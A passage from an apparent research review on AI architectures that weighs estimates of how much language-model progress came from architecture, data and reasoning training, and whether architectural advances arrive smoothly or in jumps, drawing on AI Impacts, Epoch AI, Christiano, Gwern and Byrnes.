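| Mamba without attention | 2023 | Falcon Mamba, 7 billion parameters (2024) | Mamba-3 (2026) | First win at small sizes, not on recall |
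| Hybrids with linear or state-space layers | 2022 | Jamba, 52 billion (2024) | Kimi K3, Nemotron 3.5 (2026) | Largest runs |
| DeepSeek's learned sparse attention | 2025 | V3.2-Exp, 671 billion (2025) | DeepSeek V4 (2026) | Largest runs |
| SubQ | 2026 | Size undisclosed (2026) | Savant (December 2026) | None shown |
| BDH | 2025 | None published | BDH-CQ, 150 million (August 2026) | None shown for language |
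| Looped models | 2018 | 3.5 billion (2025) | Ouro, 2.6 billion (2025) | None clear |
| Diffusion models | 2021 | LLaDA, 8 billion (2025) | 100 billion (2025) | None clear |

The two challengers that reached the largest runs both kept the transformer's ability to look up individual tokens. Tan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion after comparing eleven leading open-weight models, and they find that attention designs are becoming more varied instead of converging on one. The shortcuts between layers, the feed-forward blocks or experts, and most of the training recipe have also stayed. So far, then, the transformer is better described as absorbing its challengers than as being replaced by them. Absorption is also easier for developers, who can change one kind of layer and reuse nearly everything else.

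One could also describe these facts as a slow replacement of the transformer, since about three quarters of Kimi K3's token-mixing layers no longer use full attention. People betting on the transformer's survival therefore need to agree on whether such a hybrid counts as a transformer. But counting layers exaggerates the change if the remaining attention layers do work that the others can't, as the recall results suggest.

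Hybrids took about two and a half years to get from Mamba to Kimi K3, close to the two or three years the transformer took. They took six years if we count from the first linear-attention paper in 2020.

This evidence covers only what developers have disclosed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the architectures of their leading models, so nobody outside knows whether those models use linear layers, learned selection or something unpublished. Their open-weight releases offer a few clues. *HySparse* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemma 3 among the models that alternate sliding windows with full attention, but a company may release an older or simpler design than the one it sells.

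Hybrids may be either rarer or more common among closed models than among published ones. Most of the large published hybrids come from Chinese developers, who have an unusually strong reason to save compute because their access to advanced chips is limited. But the closed developers serve far more customers and have more to gain from making long texts cheaper to process. If one of them had found something better than attention, it would have good reason to keep it secret. Outsiders might see only lower prices or longer contexts, which better chips and software could also explain.

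## How much of recent progress came from architecture?

Architectural changes probably account for only a small part of the progress in language models since 2019. In small training runs, the architectural refinements published from 2019 to 2025 cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 3.7, while better training data cut it by a factor of 12. Training budgets grew by far more than either factor, and a new kind of post-training brought a roughly tenfold gain without a new architecture. The largest architectural change, from the LSTM to the transformer, came before this period. Estimates of its value range from about 7-fold to about 350-fold, and the highest is an extrapolation to 2023 training budgets.

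### Why "algorithmic progress" is a remainder

Developers often change a model's compute, data, architecture and training recipe at once. Outsiders can usually estimate the compute but know much less about the rest. Researchers therefore work out how much of the improvement the extra compute explains, and call what remains "algorithmic progress".

Suppose a 2025 model trained with 10^22 FLOP performs as well as a model built with 2019 methods and trained with 10^24 FLOP. That counts as a hundredfold gain in compute efficiency, whether it came from a new kind of layer, a better optimizer or cleaner text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* sorts such gains into five categories and puts architecture in the same one as tokenizers and optimizers.

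Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, argues that most of this remainder came from better data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which he says has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes the difference to training text that developers selected or generated to teach the skills that tests measure. He is judging from experience and has not measured the effect, but he proposed checking it by training old and new designs on both old and new data, with the same compute.

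Anson Ho came to a similar view in his February 2026 review for Epoch AI. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho doubts the two designs differ enough to explain such a large factor. He thinks better data and scale-dependent gains both contribute, though he isn't sure they explain all of it.

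Some of the gain from data also comes from compute. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Researchers typically count only the compute used to train the small model, so the gain from the larger model's compute gets counted as algorithmic progress.

### The 2024 estimate

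Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, made the best-known attempt to measure the remainder. They collected about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores on the Penn Treebank or on two collections of Wikipedia text. They then fitted a version of Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law in which each parameter and each token of data becomes more useful every year:

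loss = A/(N·e^(g·t))^p + B/(D·e^(h·t))^q

N and D are again parameters and training tokens, and t is time in years. g and h are the rates at which developers learned to get more out of each parameter and each token. Compute is proportional to N·D, so the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(g + h) years.

The result was a halving about every 8 months, or a 2.8-fold gain a year, with large uncertainty. The March 2024 version of the paper by Ho and colleagues gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. The conference version, which combines results from many variants of the formula, gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months.

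Their total gain of 22,000-fold comes from extending this rate over the nine years from 2014 to 2023 (Gundlach and colleagues give the period as 2012 to 2023). No comparison in the dataset showed a gain of even 10,000-fold. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same nine years, so it accounts for nearly 60% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

Ho and colleagues also compared pairs of models and split the improvement from one to the other among several factors, averaging each factor's contribution over every order in which the changes could have happened. Between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3, more parameters account for 63% of the improvement, more data for 30% and better use of data for 7%. Across all their comparisons, algorithms account for 5% to 40%. These shares are upper limits for architecture, because the formula gives the same result whether a network learns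 more from the same text or is trained on better text.

### What the transformer was worth

To estimate the transformer's value, Ho and colleagues added a constant to the formula that multiplied the predicted loss of the 103 transformers in their data but not of the 127 other models. The transformer lowered the loss by about 5%. Because the fitted curves are so flat, an older architecture would have needed several times as much compute to achieve the same:

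| Version | Compute-equivalent gain | Interval | Share of all algorithmic gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 7.2 | 3.3 to 45.7 (95%) | about 20% |
| Conference version | 9.6 | 4.3 to 34.5 (90%) | about 23% |

Either figure equals about two years of progress at the estimated rate.

Gundlach and colleagues, however, write that Ho and colleagues attribute a 60-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The number most likely comes from Hernandez and Brown, who found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 recurrent translator on English to French with 61 times less compute. Both versions quote this result as an example. The comparison covers a single task and includes three years of other improvements, such as adding attention to recurrent translators.

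The mix-up matters because a figure of 60 seems to support Gundlach and colleagues' own estimate of 77 at 2017 training budgets. Ho and colleagues' actual estimate is about a tenth of that, and both of their intervals end well below 60.

Ho and colleagues' estimate may be too low, though. By using a single constant for all transformers, they assume that the gain hardly depends on the size of the run. In the conference version, the estimated gain rises only from 8.4 at 10^22 FLOP to 9.6 at 10^25. If the transformer's curve is steeper than the LSTM's, as the experiments described earlier suggest, one constant will understate the gain in large runs. They also did not control for context length, and longer contexts favour the transformer.

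### Selection bias

The formula also assumes that every developer in a given year is equally efficient. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that some developers have better methods than others, and that this affects how much data and compute they choose to use.

The bias could go either way. If developers with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes their success to the extra data and underestimates progress. The fit overestimates progress if better methods let developers use less data. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress was 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

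One piece of evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues' fit overestimates the rate of progress. The exponent q, which describes how quickly loss falls with more data, is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in their fit. The fit calculates the rate of progress by dividing the yearly fall in loss by q, so if q were nine times too small, progress would look nine times too fast. Compute needs would then have halved about every six years instead of every eight months. In his Epoch review, Anson Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

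Whitfill offers the factor of nine only as a first pass, and it is probably too large. The 0.37 comes from experiments whose fits included a floor for the loss, while Ho and colleagues mostly left it out. Leaving out the floor makes a curve look flatter, but it should also reduce the yearly fall in loss by a similar proportion, so the ratio between the slope and the yearly fall would change little. Ho and colleagues report that including a floor made no practical difference to their halving times.

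By Whitfill's formula, selection could explain the whole gap only if developers with ten times as much data as their contemporaries got about an eighth as much from each token. Some difference is plausible, because many of the smaller models were trained on the same collections of text they were tested on, while the largest were trained on general web text, but an eightfold difference seems large.

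### Old and new models on old and new data

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, published by the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han reported an experiment much like the one Millidge had proposed. They took one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered by a program trained to recognize useful text.

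They trained small models on combinations of these, each with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP of compute. Since a model's loss depends on the text it trained on, they compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed to match the 2019 score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest model recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of these gains.

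Every recipe was a transformer, so the experiment measures how much developers refined one architecture. It provides no evidence about the value of replacing that architecture. The 3.7 figure also includes gains from better optimizers, learning-rate schedules and initialization, so architecture alone contributed less.

Other measurements of the gains from refinements are similar. As described earlier, Gundlach and colleagues found a combined gain of 1.3 to 2.7 from four refinements. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* (Josephson, 2025) reports a combined gain of about 3.5 from layer normalization, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention.

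The gains from data and models overlap. Multiplying them gives a 44-fold gain, but Patel and Han's joint estimate of 1.57-fold a year gives only about 15-fold over six years. So once a model has the 2025 data, the 2025 recipe seems to add only about a 1.25-fold gain, though the margin of error is wide. The refinements may help less in this case because some of them work better in larger runs, and a model with modern data needs only about 7 × 10^17 FLOP to match the old score. Architecture's percentage share of the progress therefore depends on which improvement one counts first.

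The choice of tests probably made data look more important. The Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suspect that such material helps little with questions in ordinary English. The datasets might rank differently on a test of coding or medicine. Ho and colleagues' estimate has less of this problem because it uses loss. That difference is also a reason not to assume that data explains two thirds of their 22,000.

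### What the experiment leaves out

Patel and Han warn that better data may matter less for large models. A small model has little capacity, so it gains from seeing only the best text. A large model can learn from almost any useful text, and strict filtering would leave so little that the model would have to train on the same material dozens of times.

The choice of data still appears to matter in larger runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites Nvidia runs that each trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using nearly 5,000 times the compute of Patel and Han's largest runs. The average score on ten tasks was 60.1 with the best of three modern datasets and 53.2 with the worst. This difference was larger than the gain from the paper's own architectural change, a small extra layer that mixes information between neighbouring tokens.

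The experiment also doesn't measure how much architecture helped to make large runs possible. As training runs grow, gradients can explode or vanish, memory can run out and training can become too slow to finish. Patel and Han think research on models since 2019 was valuable mainly for overcoming such limits, and they include mixtures of experts and sparse attention as examples. One study cited by Forethought estimates that mixtures of experts bring a gain of 7 or more in large runs. If that is right, this one change exceeds the entire 3.7.

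In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* (June 2026), Patel had already argued that data drives progress. He reasoned that open models trail closed ones by only about four months, and that competitors can copy data by distilling a model's answers but can't copy its architecture or training tricks that way. His argument is weaker evidence than the experiment, because competitors also copy published architectures quickly, as Z.ai did with DeepSeek's sparse attention.

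All of these limits help explain why Patel and Han's yearly rate is so much lower than other estimates:

| Estimate | Gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | Small runs, public recipes and data |
| Ho and colleagues | About 3 | Loss, before post-training |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | About 6, or 2.7 to 3.5 with another method | Test scores, with some post-training |
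| Epoch AI | About 10 | A best guess that includes post-training |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | About 60 | The cheapest model yet to reach a given score |

The last figure describes how quickly others can match an existing capability, which is easier than reaching it first. None of the five figures is an estimate of architectural progress, and the higher ones include more kinds of improvement unrelated to architecture.

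### A large gain without a new architecture

The clearest case is reasoning training. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the value of this training in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* in August 2025.

They fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's earlier models, and used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1. It would have needed about nine times as much on a test of graduate-level science questions, and around ten times as much on two mathematics tests. Yet the reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

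The gain from reasoning is about as large as Ho and colleagues' estimate for the transformer, but well below Gundlach and colleagues'. The comparison is loose, because the transformer's gain is measured by loss on ordinary text, while the reasoning gain is measured on tests that suit reasoning. About a tenth of the tests that Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement. The reasoning estimates also rest on few models and on guesses about which model each reasoning model came from.

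Part of the gain also comes from using more compute each time the model runs. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Ho and Berg attribute roughly half of the gain to the training and half to longer thinking, which made its answers 10 to 20 times longer. Reasoning models therefore make it more valuable to have an architecture that generates text with less compute, even though the original gain did not depend on such an architecture.

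OpenAI's figures show how much a developer can improve its products while its models' prediction error barely changes. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the models' loss on held-out text before post-training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

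This may understate progress in pretraining, because a developer can use a more efficient architecture to make a model cheaper instead of more accurate, and the loss would stay the same. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, and a tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may also have affected the figures.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A new architecture could have caused this change, but so could larger training runs or better data, and we can't tell which from losses and release dates alone.

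## Does architectural progress come in small steps or in jumps?

Architectures sometimes change abruptly, but the best results in AI have mostly improved without large jumps. The transformer probably put language modelling at most a few years ahead of its earlier trend. A bigger jump is possible, since a few other technologies have made more than a century's worth of progress at once. Smooth improvement in results is also weak evidence that designs change smoothly, because developers tend to adopt a new design as soon as it is slightly better than the old one.

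### Three things that can jump

People who argue about jumps in AI often mean different things by "jump". Some mean an abrupt change in design, as when attention replaced recurrence. Others mean an abrupt change in performance at a fixed budget, which the compute-equivalent gain measures. Still others mean that the performance record (the best result anyone has achieved by a given date) rises far above its earlier trend.

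A radically new architecture does not always bring a jump in performance. The LSTM translators of 2014 had almost nothing in common with the statistical systems they replaced, but five of them combined scored only 1.5 BLEU points above a statistical baseline.

A large gain at a fixed budget can also produce only a small jump in the record. Suppose the largest training budgets quadruple every year and other improvements triple what each unit of compute achieves, so effective compute grows twelvefold a year. A new architecture with a fourfold gain would then put the record only about seven months ahead of trend (ln 4 / ln 12 = 0.56 years). If its inventors had only a quarter of the leading budget, their first model would match the incumbent's and the record would not jump.

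### Measuring a jump in years of progress

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, measures how often technologies jump. AI Impacts is a research group that studies the future of AI, and it wanted a baseline for judging whether AI might advance abruptly. It defines the size of a jump as

(improvement over the last record) / (earlier progress per year) − (years since the last record)

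*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) describes a real jump in the record span for suspension bridges. The record grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or about 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat it by more than 500 metres, a jump equal to over 130 years of progress at the earlier rate.

AI Impacts calls a jump large if it is worth at least 100 years of progress, and robust if, in the researchers' judgment, the new point clearly lies outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 37 trends and reports ten events that caused large, robust jumps. (AI Impacts' main page counts 38 trends, 12 of which had at least one such jump.) Besides the bridge, the events were an Egyptian pyramid, a giant steamship, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop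 transatlantic flight, a German long-range gun, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a new superconductor.

Several of these cases suggest how an architecture might cause a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before 1919, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly that far. When they could, they were about four times as fast as the fastest liner. A new architecture could likewise improve for years on small problems without affecting the leading results, then cause a jump once it met some other requirement, such as training stably at large scale. Grace notes that people could have predicted the jump that intercontinental missiles caused, because rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds and a rocket needs a very high speed to cross an ocean at all.

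Superconductivity looks more like a change in the rate of progress. The highest temperature at which any known material conducts without resistance had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, but after the discovery of a new family of materials in 1986, it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. One member of the family caused a jump in 1987 equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, but the faster rate lasted longer and arguably mattered more. An architecture with a steeper scaling curve would similarly speed up progress.

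Some jumps happen only because nobody had been trying to improve the measure. The German gun fired shells about 25 miles high in 1918, when the previous record was about one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time but not worth building, since it was inaccurate and served mainly to frighten Parisians. Jumps should be rarer in measures that many well-funded groups are trying to improve, such as the loss of language models today.

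The size of a jump also depends heavily on how researchers extend the earlier trend. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the accelerating curve that warship sizes had been following.

The same problem affects AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. AI Impacts concludes that it was not a ten-year jump by any of three measures. AlexNet was three years ahead of the trend if we extrapolate the error rate in a straight line, four if we extrapolate its logarithm, and six if we extrapolate its reciprocal. But the contest had been held only twice before, so the earlier rate of progress comes from a single year-to-year change. The winning error rates were 28.2%, 25.8% and, for AlexNet without extra training images, 16.4%. If the earlier improvement had been 1.2 points a year instead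 of 2.4, the three-year jump would have been almost seven. Two points also can't show whether a trend is straight, so the conclusion is weak.

Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best chess program on one well-known list never jumped by the equivalent of more than ten years of progress at the previous rate.

### How the choice of cases affects the count

AI Impacts found large, robust jumps in 32% of the trends it examined. That overstates how common such jumps are, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. It describes its figures as a loose upper bound.

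In *Added techprior database* (2020), the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem by taking technologies from a general list, a Wikipedia history. He judged, mostly from their Wikipedia articles, whether each had advanced abruptly. For example, he counted aviation as a big discontinuity because of the Wright brothers. Of 50 technologies, he thought 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, or 24% of the technologies.

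He then guessed that about a third of these 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That gives 4 in 50, which he rounds up to about 10%. Excluding printing, the big jumps came an average of 88 years after 1750, or after the technology's start if that was later. He therefore estimates that the chance of a big jump is about 1% a year for technologies that do jump, and 0.1% a year for a technology nobody knows anything else about. For AI he raises the overall chance to 30%, but says this adjustment rests on forecasting experience, not a formal method.

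Sempere's list has its own bias. The Wikipedia editors chose technologies for their historical importance rather than for their jumps, but a technology may have become important because it advanced suddenly. Many entries are also very broad. Aviation contains thousands of inventions, so a jump somewhere in its history is little evidence about whether a particular new wing will produce one. Similarly, a 10% chance that AI jumps at some point would imply a much smaller chance that any given architecture causes a jump.

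Both studies covered eight of the same technologies. AI Impacts found large, robust jumps in three of them, which fits Sempere's guess of one in three, but eight technologies are too few to confirm it. Both studies suggest that large jumps are uncommon but do happen. Neither study sampled neural network architectures without regard to their success, so neither directly measures how often architectural progress comes in jumps.

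### Did the transformer cause a jump?

A commenter in an online debate about sudden AI progress argued that the transformer is hard to see in the trend of language benchmarks. The commenter wrote that progress on the Penn Treebank was roughly smooth from 2014 and continued at about the same rate through 2017 and 2018, when the first transformers appeared.

Four well-known results on that benchmark allow a rough check, with each loss calculated from the published perplexity.

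| Model | Date | Perplexity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large LSTM | September 2014 | 78.4 | 4.36 |
| Refined LSTM that adapts as it reads the test text | November 2017 | 47.7 | 3.86 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 35.8 | 3.58 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 20.5 | 3.02 |

Between the two LSTMs, the loss fell by about 0.16 a year. At that rate, AI Impacts' formula puts GPT-2 about seven months ahead of trend, and GPT-3 a little over two years ahead of the point GPT-2 had reached. The claim is therefore right about 2017 and 2018. But it doesn't hold if we extend it to GPT-3, because from late 2017 to 2020 the loss fell by about 0.34 a year, twice as fast as before.

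The comparison favours the GPT models because they were trained on far more text than the small Penn Treebank training set. It also can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the 14,000-fold increase in training compute between the first transformers and GPT-3. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, sees a similar pattern in a wider collection of language models, where progress doesn't seem to have jumped with the transformer, though its slope may have become steeper. One estimate from those data is that the slope changed by less than a factor of two.

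We can also convert estimates of the transformer's compute-equivalent gain into years of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress halved the compute needed for a given loss about every eight months. The last column shows the result if progress before the transformer was only half as fast.

| Estimated gain | Years of progress at one halving per 8 months | Years at one halving per 16 months |
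|---|---|---|
| 9.6 (Ho and colleagues) | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 77 (Gundlach and colleagues, 2017 budgets) | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 352 (Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 budgets) | 5.6 | 11.3 |

Only the highest estimate combined with the slower rate passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. At one halving every eight months, a ten-year jump would require a gain of about 33,000-fold. A threshold that suits bridges and ships is therefore almost impossible to reach in a field that improves this quickly. AI Impacts' method can find no jump in AI even when there have been advances that most researchers would consider enormous.

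Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, expects AI to improve fairly continuously, but the transformer's first results surprised him. In a 2021 discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research institute MIRI who expects abrupt progress, Christiano read the original paper as showing a gain in compute efficiency of about 100-fold on English-to-German translation and 10-fold on English-to-French, and he counted this as evidence against his own view. A later reader checked the paper's figures and got gains ranging from none to more than 300-fold, depending on which systems are compared. On English-to-German, for instance, the smaller transformer beat Google's single LSTM system with about a seventh of the compute, and a combination of several such systems with about a fiftieth. The second comparison overstates the gain because combining systems uses compute inefficiently.

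### Would progress have stalled without it?

Earlier in the same discussion, Christiano had declined to count the switch from LSTMs to transformers as evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because he thought its measured effect was not that big. The writer Gwern objects that this overlooks what the transformer made possible. He argues that recurrent language models stopped benefiting from more compute at around 100 million parameters, as Kaplan and colleagues' curves suggest. Without the transformer, he says, OpenAI might have spent $10 million on a recurrent version of GPT-3, seen little improvement and given up. The field would then have stalled, and nobody would have been surprised. He thinks we can observe this alternative history, because no recurrent network appeared that could keep the trend going.

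Christiano replied that nobody can observe an alternative history this way, because it depends on what researchers would have done instead. Translation systems that combined attention with LSTMs were already popular by 2017. He asked whether Gwern was imagining a world in which nobody had proposed attention, one in which the idea went unnoticed, or one in which people used it widely but never thought of removing the LSTM. Christiano finds some of these worlds implausible, and a stall in an implausible world is weak evidence about how progress normally works.

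Recent architectures partly support Christiano's view. Like an LSTM, Mamba and the newer linear-attention layers carry a fixed-size state, but they train efficiently on current hardware and match transformers on many tasks. Researchers could probably have found something like them without the transformer. But Mamba came six years after the transformer, and its developers could draw on years of work on training large transformers. Gwern makes a similar point about other designs without attention, whose inventors often started from a modern transformer and removed parts. Without the transformer, progress would therefore probably have continued, but perhaps with a delay of several years.

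Christiano and Gwern are partly arguing about different kinds of jumps. Christiano mainly expects smooth progress in results that many people are trying to improve, and the best results did improve fairly smoothly. Gwern's claim is about how valuable the transformer is compared with its alternatives. Results could be much better than they would have been without the transformer and still have improved smoothly, because developers used its advantage gradually, by training larger and larger models.

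Christiano also said he would expect a sudden jump if leading developers had budgets of 10^30 FLOP but were using methods that stop improving at 10^25 FLOP, and someone then found a method more than ten times as good at the larger budget. Results could improve very quickly because the compute would already be available. He doubts this will happen, since he expects progress to become smoother in better-funded fields. He also expects training budgets to be close to what developers can afford by then, so they could not scale up a new method as they did the transformer. Scaling up a billion-dollar training run by another factor of 14,000 would cost $14 trillion at constant prices.

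In the 2021 discussion, Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever idea on a heavily studied problem did more good than spending four times as much on compute, and that he would be more surprised each year. Yudkowsky expected more advances as large as the transformer. Reasoning training, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, was worth roughly ten times as much compute on some tests, well above Christiano's threshold. But it changed the training recipe rather than the architecture, and part of the gain came from longer answers. Among recent architectures, Kimi Linear's gain over full attention was equivalent to only about 1.16 times as much compute in its developer's own comparison. Mixtures of experts may be worth 7 times as much compute or more, but they have been in development since 1991. Christiano's expectation has therefore held up better for architecture than for AI methods in general.

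### Why new designs arrive barely ahead

Thane Ruthenis, an independent researcher, expects AI's next major advance to come from outside language models. He accepts that performance may improve smoothly even if designs do not. He points out that cars did not come from breeding better horses, nor refrigerators from improving cold cellars. He expects the most important new designs to come from research that is currently unpopular.

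People replying to Ruthenis noted that early cars were only a little better than horses, and that early refrigerators could contaminate their ice with ammonia. Of his examples, only rockets seem to have brought a jump in performance. Ruthenis suggested that a new approach usually starts out promising in theory but bad in practice, that people improve it in prototypes few others notice, and that it enters the market as soon as it is slightly better than the old approach. This would make the record of performance look continuous even though the technology had changed completely.

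The formula for scale-dependent gains leads to the same conclusion. The new architecture's gain is 1 at the crossover point, so if developers switch there, the record doesn't jump, but it starts to improve faster because the new scaling curve is steeper. With Gundlach and colleagues' fitted exponents, 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, the logarithm of the reducible loss would fall about 1.4 times as fast for the same growth in compute. This is consistent with the estimate that the slope changed by less than a factor of two.

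Progress can jump if developers switch to a new architecture long after the crossover point, because the available gain has grown in the meantime. By the same fits, the transformer would have overtaken the LSTM at about 10^13 FLOP, a budget researchers had passed many years before 2017. The estimated gain of 77 suggests that the record might have jumped by about four years' worth of progress when the transformer arrived, but the Penn Treebank results show no jump that large. The true gain may have been smaller, or the first transformers may have been too small and too poorly tuned to show it. The benchmark's small training set may also have limited the benefit of using compute more efficiently.

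Ruthenis's explanation also has limits. It works when a prototype can improve out of sight and users can switch a few at a time, but not when the new technology must pass a threshold before it is useful, as with the transatlantic flight and the missile. A developer could also keep a much better architecture secret and improve it for a year or two before releasing a model, so outsiders would see a jump where insiders had seen gradual improvement.

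Kwa thought there was a 50% chance that another big architectural innovation would change only the slope of progress, and expected that any jump might be quite small. He and others argued that for one innovation to lead to an AI takeover within a year, about eight years of normal progress would have to happen in that year, which is closer to an eightfold increase in the rate of progress. By the estimate above, the transformer brought less than a twofold increase.

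### The case for a sudden change of paradigm

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain might inform AI safety, thinks the next important design could be a far more abrupt change than the transformer was. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that human intelligence relies on a fairly simple learning algorithm that language models lack and that someone will eventually discover. He expects the result to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that could, for example, found and run a large company without human help.

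Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its outer layer, the cortex, consists of roughly 100 million repeating units with a similar structure, and its design must be simple enough for a small genome to specify. The same brain design allowed people to invent farming, science and computers. He concludes that a powerful general learning algorithm exists and that nobody has yet reproduced it, despite decades of work.

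He guesses, based on his views about what the brain computes, that training such a system would take about a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. Google's 2022 model PaLM used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the new system would need around 2.5 × 10^21. A gaming graphics processor that performed 10^14 operations a second could do this in about ten months. The new design would do better than a current flagship model with a 40,000th of the compute, if the flagship's training run uses 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed halves every eight months, this would be a jump equal to about ten years of progress, larger than nearly all the estimates above for the transformer.

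Byrnes also thinks it would take very little work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, to get from the first impressive version to AI that surpasses humans at almost everything. Most of the delays that earlier architectures faced would then disappear. Developers would not need larger data centres or a long series of trial runs, and tens of thousands of groups could afford to train the system. But he bases these numbers largely on judgment, and in the essay he does not defend his belief that language models can never reach this level.

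*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, his later post, connects this view to the history of language models. He estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than a tenfold gain. He takes this as weak support for the idea that researchers quickly get close to the best that a given approach can do. If so, a new approach might also reach most of its potential quickly, without a long series of refinements. He associates the idea with Christiano, who nevertheless expects progress to be much more gradual.

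The history of tuning is less favourable to Byrnes. ResNet-50 and the LSTM were still improving substantially many years after they were introduced. Those improvements may have been small compared with the difference between paradigms, but they took much more than a few dozen person-years of work across the field.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considered a related argument years earlier. It grants that people might discover a simple technology in one or two steps, each worth a great deal, but society has invented many simple things and large jumps are still rare. To expect one here, we would need a reason to think that intelligence is simpler than other inventions, or that simple inventions often cause jumps. The argument could also support gradual progress if deep learning is already the simple algorithm, because the remaining progress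 would come mostly from hardware and adjustment, which would usually be gradual.

Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a large potential profit, especially ones that people could have made years earlier. He offers as exceptions wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that remains unproven despite a $1 million prize and might have a short proof. These examples show that simple ideas can go undiscovered, but wheeled suitcases attracted far less money and talent than AI does now.

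One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* objected that several recent designs, including Mamba, match the transformer without substantially beating it. If very different designs perform about equally well, the main limits may be compute and data, and a better design might not help much. Another reader answered that these designs may share a limit because they all use the same general approach to learning. That seems right, since Mamba and the transformer both learn to predict text by gradient descent. We can therefore infer little from their similar performance about a system that learns in some other way.

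Other readers expected a new paradigm to work badly before it works well, as most technologies do. They also expected it to need a great deal of compute when it first reached a high level, and to become efficient only later. If so, developers would have warning and time to respond. This is the strongest reply, because it fits nearly every architecture discussed so far, including those that eventually became very efficient. Byrnes can answer that a system able to learn any subject on its own might go from useless to very useful in one short step. No past architecture resembles that, so the history can make his scenario less likely but can't rule it out.

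One reader also argued that if language models fail to reach AGI, there is little reason to expect a different paradigm within five or ten years. Another replied that compute had recently become cheap enough to make a new paradigm more likely. By a rough estimate, a human brain performs about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a lifetime, and a training run of that size cost around $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 in 2030. This would let many more groups test unusual designs at a realistic size. The same reader thought this could not by itself justify putting the probability of a new paradigm within ten years above about 25%.

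### The record since 2024

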